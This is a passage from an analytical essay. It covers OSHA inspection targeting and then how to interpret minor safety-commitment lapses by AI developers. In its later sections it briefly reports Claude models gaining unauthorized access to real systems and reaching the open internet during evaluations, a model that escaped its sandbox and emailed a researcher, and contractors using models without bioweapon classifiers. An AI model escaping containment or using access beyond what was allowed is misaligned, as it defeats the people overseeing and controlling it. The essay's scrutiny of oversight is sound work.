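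The earlier estimate of around 3 percent from a federal lottery comes from a previous version of the same study. It measures the effect of being on the inspection list, but OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces listed. Arnold Ventures puts the effect of an actual inspection at 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries, with a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. That estimate doesn't adjust for OSHA's later inspections of about a quarter of the comparison workplaces, which would make the two groups more alike. The published estimate of 9 percent is probably higher mainly because it adjusts for those inspections. It also covers an extra year.

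The researchers then estimated what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections at other workplaces. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results.

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual program |
|---|---|
| High injury rate two years earlier (actual program) | 1.0 times |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
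| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Largest predicted reduction from an inspection | 2.2 times |

The four-year rule achieves most of the gain without machine learning. A single year's injury rate is a poor predictor because it depends so much on chance. Suppose a factory with 50 workers has three injuries in an average year. About one year in 30, it will have seven or more by chance, a rate of at least 14 per 100 workers, which was enough for the primary list in 2008. When an inspector arrives two years later, the factory will probably be back to about three injuries a year.

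Part of the gain may come from inspecting larger workplaces, because OSHA used injury rates while the alternatives appear to use numbers of injuries. A 9 percent reduction prevents nine injuries at a workplace that would otherwise have 100, but less than one at a workplace that would have ten. Inspecting large workplaces can therefore prevent more injuries even if their injury rates are lower.

These results concern injury histories, not violation histories. According to the study's appendix, Johnson and colleagues used each workplace's past injuries, size, industry and location. They also included whether OSHA had ever inspected the workplace and whether it had recently investigated a complaint there, but not the workplace's own citations. The study therefore doesn't show whether adding violations would improve the predictions. Researchers could test this by adding citations per inspection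 to the same models.

OSHA still relies on injury rates. Fisher Phillips' *OSHA’s Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect* describes a later version of the program that uses employers' own reports to choose workplaces outside construction. Finkel objects that this sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules and misses others that underreport injuries or have hazards that have not yet caused serious harm.

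### Highest risk and largest benefit

The most dangerous workplace is not always the one where an inspection would help most. The benefit of a visit is

injuries prevented = injuries expected without an inspection × share that the inspection would prevent

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, make the case for targeting workplaces that respond well to inspections. Suppose one factory is expected to have 20 injuries, but its managers ignore inspectors, so a visit would prevent only 2 percent of them, or 0.4 injuries. Another is expected to have 10, but its managers would fix whatever an inspector pointed out, so a visit would prevent 15 percent, or 1.5 injuries. Although the first factory has twice the risk, a visit to the second would prevent almost four times as many injuries.

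Their results suggest that the distinction made little difference for OSHA, since the two methods would have prevented 2.1 and 2.2 times as many injuries as the actual program. Risk is also easier to predict than benefit, because researchers can compare a workplace's predicted injuries with its later injuries but cannot observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection.

The appendix includes a further test on lists from 2007 to 2010. At the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, selection for inspection prevented about 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year. At those with the largest predicted benefit, it prevented about 0.6 to 0.7. The estimates are too uncertain to say which method is better, but targeting risk, the simpler method, did at least as well.

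The distinction between how dangerous a company is and how it responds to inspections could matter more when regulators target chronic violators. A company that has ignored five citations may be very dangerous and also unlikely to respond to a sixth. A regulator that only wants to predict accidents should count all five violations as evidence of danger. A regulator deciding where to send an inspector also needs to know whether the company fixed anything after the earlier visits. If it didn't, a court order or a withdrawal order may achieve more than another ordinary inspection.

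### Learning only from inspected sites

Once a regulator starts using a model, the model's rankings influence which new records the regulator collects. Suppose two industries each have severe violations at 10 percent of their sites, but inspectors visit 90 sites in the first and ten in the second. They can expect to find nine violations in the first industry and one in the second. A model trained on these totals would direct even more visits to the first industry, although the two are equally risky.

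Using hit rates instead of totals removes that error, but a hit rate based on few visits can still be misleading. There is a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that the ten visits to the second industry find nothing. A model that estimated risk directly from that result would put the industry's risk at zero, and inspectors who followed it strictly would never return to discover the mistake.

Inspecting some sites at random would give the EPA data on sites that its model ranks as safe, and managers at those sites could not count on never seeing an inspector. It would also find fewer violators. Suppose the EPA chose 10 percent of its 1,190 hazardous-waste inspections at random, and 10 percent of those found a severe violator, compared with 40 percent of the inspections chosen by the model. The 119 random inspections would find about 12 severe violators instead of 48, which would reduce the total found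 by about 7.5 percent.

### How firms adapt

Firms can also change their behavior to avoid selection. Space War's *Machine learning could help regulators identify environmental violations* warns that an operator who understood a model could manipulate data to get a low risk score, or improve compliance only when an inspection seemed likely.

Johnson and colleagues checked whether employers near OSHA's injury-rate cutoffs were hiding injuries to avoid inspections. A workplace just above the primary cutoff was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than one just below it. If employers had been hiding injuries, unusually many would have reported rates just below the cutoff, but the researchers found no sign of this. Workplaces above the cutoff that OSHA did not inspect also had no fewer injuries the following year than those below it.

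This is only limited reassurance about other programs. OSHA did not tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed every year, so employers could hardly have aimed for a rate just below them. The criteria for severe violators, however, are public and stay the same for years.

Severe violators contest their citations more often than other employers. In OSHA's 2013 review, 44 percent of severe violator cases were under contest, compared with 8 percent of cases nationally. Over five months, 11 of the 191 cases left the program because a settlement or ruling had removed or downgraded the citations. OSHA allows this in a settlement only if new evidence justifies it, so some of these employers may never have belonged on the list. The higher contest rate may simply reflect larger fines. But someone who reads only final records will miss violations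 that an employer negotiated away, whether or not the hazards were real.

### Easy violations and grave ones

A regulator that judges its inspectors by hit rate encourages them to look for violations that are easy to find. Conversable Economist gives an example from tax enforcement. Ten audits of people with very high incomes might find nothing in nine cases but recover $500,000 in the tenth. Audits of low-income workers who claim a tax credit prove wrongdoing more often but recover much less.

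The same problem can arise with safety inspections. Suppose an inspector can visit ten warehouses and expect to find blocked exits at eight of them, or spend the same time on one chemical plant with a 20 percent chance of finding a defective relief system. The warehouse visits would find more violations, an expected eight compared with 0.2 at the plant. Suppose also that a blocked exit adds a one in 100,000 chance of a death, and a defective relief system adds a one in 1,000 chance of an explosion that kills 15 people. Fixing the violations would then prevent an expected 0.00008 deaths at the warehouses and 0.003 at the plant, almost 40 times as many.

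Training a model to predict severe violations only partly solves this problem, because severe violations also differ greatly in the harm they can cause. Predicting the size of a violation helps, as it did for water pollution. For explosions, a regulator would also have to estimate how many people each violation puts at risk, and past citations rarely contain that information.

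## Reading the minor lapses of AI developers

Even regulators that can visit only a few plants have inspection records to learn from, but no agency regularly inspects AI developers. Most of what outsiders know about developers' lapses comes from the companies themselves, evaluators they invite in, and journalists and campaigners who notice a missing document.

A lapse here is a small departure from a developer's own safety commitments or from a legal duty. The fear is that a developer will break a commitment at a safety threshold where keeping it would require delaying, restricting or abandoning something valuable.

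### Lapses at three developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that commits it to testing models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when a model passes set thresholds. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the company's first review of its compliance. Anthropic had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to its provisional tests. It had also run some tests without standard techniques that might have slightly improved the models' performance, such as counting a model's best answer from several attempts.

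Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, and its models were still well short of the thresholds. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better compliance tracking.

Google's best-known lapse was a late model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. In 2024 Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement in which developers promised governments that they would report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, and published a six-page one 22 days later, on April 16. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, includes in its timeline Google's explanation that the release was "experimental".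 Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google had promised a full technical report only once the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

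OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. According to Nolan, the company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini, two of its other models, did better on many benchmarks. Whether this was a lapse depends on whether OpenAI's commitments covered models less capable than its best.

The most serious lapse on this list, and arguably not a minor one, involved safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block answers that could help someone build such a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate them. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the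 logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. It had used a Claude model to search what people had typed during those 11 months. The search flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. But its February report had not considered these platforms, so Anthropic revised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

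In April 2026 an outside tip exposed another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers.

The last case is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold in Anthropic's policy as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, which put the best estimate slightly under two and added that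 the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In an amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

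### What the law now requires

Google and Anthropic made these commitments voluntarily. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, so a 22-day gap like Google's could now be a violation. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

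Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most advanced models. They also agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Neither set of rules will produce anything like MSHA's citation data. SB 53's definition of a critical incident mostly covers events in which someone is hurt or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The gap in Anthropic's biological filters would probably fall outside it. California also keeps incident reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. The summaries will help show how common incidents are, but they won't identify the developers involved.

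### Too few developers to measure anything

The research on repeated violations followed 9,004 factories, and the research on near misses followed 27,446 mines. Perhaps half a dozen companies develop frontier AI, and few of them have publicly faced a costly safety threshold.

Suppose six developers had each faced such a threshold and three had breached it. If all three had earlier lapses on record, compared with one of the three that kept their commitments, the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 1/3, or 3. But a pattern this strong would turn up one time in five even if lapses and breaches were unrelated. Six cases are too few to distinguish a strong warning sign from a worthless one, and the real number of cases is smaller. Any ratio for AI developers is therefore a guess or comes from another industry.

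Evidence about AI developers also reaches the public differently. An employer can contest an OSHA citation, but it can't choose what the inspector publishes. For its study of research speed, METR worked from records and interviews that Anthropic provided between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still tell readers where a redaction mattered.

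Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither. But a veto can distort the record without leaving any sign in published reviews, because outsiders may never hear of a review that a company blocked.

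An AI developer's rules and the people responsible for them also change faster than a paper mill's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect less than three years after version 1.0. In October 2024, the company disclosed lapses in following version 1.0 and replaced that version the same day. Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish as the officer responsible for the policy at that time, but McCandlish held the post again by November 2026. Assessing whether Anthropic's compliance has improved since 2024 would therefore mean comparing its conduct under different rules.

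### Why a candid developer can look worse

A developer that searches hard for its own failures will find more to report than one that never searches. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These were too serious to count as minor lapses, but the searches for them illustrate the problem. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and asked whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which models had reached the open internet.

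The public record of lapses also depends on which ones developers publish. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards. Rivals may have had no such failures, may not have found them, or may have kept them private.

A published lapse could even be evidence of lower risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 80 percent of the developers that would breach a costly threshold have a gap in their filters, compared with 40 percent of those that would not. Suppose also that the developers that would breach publish one gap in ten, while the others find and publish half of theirs. Then 8 percent of the developers that would breach have a published gap, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4, so a published gap should lower the estimated risk of a breach, even though gaps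 themselves are twice as common at the riskier developers.

If outsiders had exposed the gap instead, and were equally likely to do so at any developer, the ratio would be 2. So it matters who found a lapse. Anthropic's late evaluations are public only because the company disclosed them. A tip revealed the contractors' stolen access, and anyone could see that Google's model card was missing. Comparisons between developers are fairest when they use lapses that anyone can see, such as failing to publish a safety report by the day of release.

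Candor is also limited evidence, because a company can admit its smaller failures and withhold the worst. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by the August report, provided Anthropic had not silently left out the worst mistakes. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. Anthropic completely redacted one incident. A Claude model that it had asked to check a draft against internal records wrote that this incident was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned, and that the company could have published an abstracted version.

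### Sorting the lapses

A lapse is more informative if it recurs after someone has told the developer about it, makes the developer's safety reports less accurate, or weakens a safeguard that also protects against disaster. The table applies these criteria to the cases above.

| Lapse | Repeated after notice | Effect on safety reports | Safeguard against disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2024) | No sign of it | None | Little effect |
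| Weak testing methods (Anthropic, 2024) | No sign of it | Could understate what models can do | Tests decide when stronger safeguards apply |
| Late model card (Google, 2025) | Partly | Left out information | Little effect, if Google tested as it described |
| No report on GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, 2025) | Unknown | Left out information | Unknown |
| Biological filters off (Anthropic, 2025–26) | Related failure on the same platforms | February rating was too low | Blocking and logging both failed |
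| Research speed (Anthropic, 2026) | Partly | More reassuring than the private version | The estimate bears on whether a threshold applies |

Violations repeated over several years predicted accidents at factories, while isolated ones did not. The clearest candidate for a repeated lapse is Anthropic's reporting on research speed. In May, METR (2026) had criticized the same section of the February risk report for not adequately supporting the report's conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one, and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

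By August, Anthropic had addressed some of the criticism by discussing partial acceleration, but its public conclusion was again more comforting than the evidence justified. The Claude model that reviewed a draft of the August report similarly called another section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted this criticism as fair but published the report without fully addressing it. Three criticisms in the same direction are more worrying than three unrelated lapses, though two came from METR and the third came from a model that Anthropic had built, as the model pointed out.

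Google's record on repeating lapses is mixed. It published the model card after criticism, and on April 28 it added that outside parties had tested the model. According to PauseAI, none of the technical reports that followed through June named those testers, although reporters had asked about them directly.

The two failures on Anthropic's feedback platforms both came to light around April 2026, so they are not a repeat after notice. They suggest a common weakness in how the company supervised outside contractors. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from the filter gap, writing that it implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

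That gap also does worst on the common-cause test, which is whether a short, realistic path leads from the lapse to the disaster. A malicious person could get hired by a vendor, ask a model for help with a weapon, and receive it. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have gotten a job at one of its vendors before April 2026. Blocking and logging should have been separate defenses, but one setting disabled both, much as poor maintenance had disabled several instruments at Texas City.

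The weak testing methods of 2024 deserve more attention than the three-day delay because they can underestimate a model's capabilities. This did little harm when Anthropic's models were far below the thresholds. For research speed, however, the margin was the difference between 1.97 and 2, so a small error in measurement or wording can decide whether readers think the company has crossed a threshold.

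### Updating a 20 percent estimate

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer would breach a costly threshold, and then learns of a lapse. The 20 percent and all the other inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. With a likelihood ratio of 1.4, the calculation is

0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35, and 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 26 percent

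With a ratio of 3, the odds become 0.75, or a probability of about 43 percent. The table shows how such ratios might arise and what happens if the reader uses an odds ratio by mistake.

| | Weak sign | Strong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that would breach and have the lapse | 70% | 60% |
| Developers that would not breach but have the lapse | 50% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio for a lapse | 1.4 | 3 |
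| Likelihood ratio for no lapse | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Odds ratio | 2.3 | 6 |
| Correct estimate after a lapse | 26% | 43% |
| Correct estimate after no lapse | 13% | 11% |
| Mistaken estimate, using the odds ratio after a lapse | 37% | 60% |

The odds ratio is the likelihood ratio for a lapse divided by the likelihood ratio for no lapse. When lapses predict serious violations, the likelihood ratio for no lapse is below 1, so a published odds ratio overstates how much a lapse should raise the estimated odds above the base rate.

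The starting estimate matters at least as much as the ratio. A reader who starts at 5 percent and applies a ratio of 3 ends at 14 percent, which is still below the other reader's starting estimate. Two people who disagree about a developer after reading the same list of lapses may have disagreed just as much before reading it.

Several lapses at one developer do not justify several separate updates. Multiplying the odds by 1.4 for each of five lapses would raise the estimate from 20 to 57 percent, while a developer with no published lapses would fall to 13 percent. The developer that disclosed more would look over four times as risky, even if the only difference was that it had searched and published. Lapses with a common cause, such as the two on Anthropic's feedback platforms, should count as little more than one lapse. The ratio of 0.6 for a clean record applies only if someone would have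 noticed a lapse. Without any outside check, the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should stay near 20 percent.

Even a ratio of 1.4 seems too high for a three-day delay that the developer itself disclosed. A ratio nearer 3 would be easier to defend for a lapse that outsiders exposed, that continued after a warning, and that misled readers about a dangerous ability. None of the documented lapses clearly meets all three conditions.

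### Warnings or noise

Those who treat lapses as warnings can point out that keeping these commitments took little work. Google could have finished a six-page document before the launch, and Anthropic could have checked that its filters were running. A company that neglects safety work when it takes a few days of staff time gives little reason to expect better when it would mean giving up a major product. AI developers' lapses may also reveal more than factories' violations do. Voluntary commitments carried no fines to push a developer to improve, so its conduct under them is closer to what it would do if left alone.

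The content of the lapses also supports this view. Several affected tests, filters and published risk ratings that developers and outsiders would rely on to recognize a costly threshold. If these are faulty, a developer could cross such a threshold without deciding to.

The opposing view is that minor lapses are too common to be informative. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all appear on the list above, and Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was also criticized for lacking detail. If every leading developer has lapsed, a lapse has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot help anyone choose between them. The procedures are also new. A company writing its first safety policy will set some deadlines badly and leave some instructions unclear, and these mistakes are weak evidence about its intentions. An isolated violation, the nearest equivalent at factories, was also a weak signal.

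Some details also count against a pattern of concealment. Anthropic spent its three late days improving its tests. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. A company that always made its reports sound reassuring would not have raised the rating.

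The argument that lapses are noise is convincing for late paperwork and unclear instructions. It is much weaker for the filter gap and the repeated problem with how Anthropic reported research speed, because neither was a formality. How common lapses are also matters less in these cases. Many developers have published something late, but far fewer are known to have left biological filters off for 11 months, though other developers may not have checked for such gaps.

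### When keeping a commitment is expensive

Both views assume, perhaps wrongly, that the habits behind small lapses also govern large decisions. A model card can be late because a team was busy or forgot the deadline. A decision to hold back a leading model would go to the chief executive, with revenue and the developer's competitive position at stake. In Harrington's model of enforcement, too, the same firm may comply when compliance is cheap and violate when it is expensive. A developer's record on paperwork and deadlines may therefore not show whether it would keep an expensive commitment.

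This possibility weakens even a good warning sign. Take the strong sign in the table, with a ratio of 3, and suppose that only a quarter of the developers that would breach would do so because of careless habits. The rest would do so because the cost was too high, and have lapses no more often than developers that would keep their commitments. The share of breaching developers with a lapse is then

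(0.25 × 60%) + (0.75 × 20%) = 30 percent

Since 20 percent of the other developers also have a lapse, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the estimate rises from 20 percent to only about 27 percent.

A few lapses are informative despite this, because the developer gained something from them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro while advertising that it beat competitors by "meaningful margins". If Google needed those 22 days to finish the card, keeping its promise would have meant holding back a leading model for three weeks. A developer would face a larger version of this choice at a costly threshold. Google and OpenAI also each argued that their model fell outside the usual practice, Google because its model was "experimental" and OpenAI because its model was "not a frontier model". A developer under much greater pressure could make the same kind of argument about a dangerous model.

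Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than any of the paperwork. According to The Next Web, Anthropic once withheld a model after it escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and emailed a researcher. That decision counts in the company's favor, but Anthropic has also rewritten its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give such people significant uplift but has concluded that they do not meet the new threshold, though they might well have met the old one.

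Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since a threshold written years earlier may prove to be poorly chosen, and it announced the change openly. In November it also declared that it had met its research threshold, which a company determined to avoid its own rules would be unlikely to volunteer. But it made that declaration in a securities filing, where misleading investors can bring legal penalties, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have been as forthcoming in a document that didn't carry those penalties.

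A count of lapses would not include the change to the weapons threshold, because a developer that rewrites a commitment before a model triggers it has not broken that commitment. Outsiders can detect such changes only by comparing each version of a policy with the previous one and checking which models the old version would have covered.
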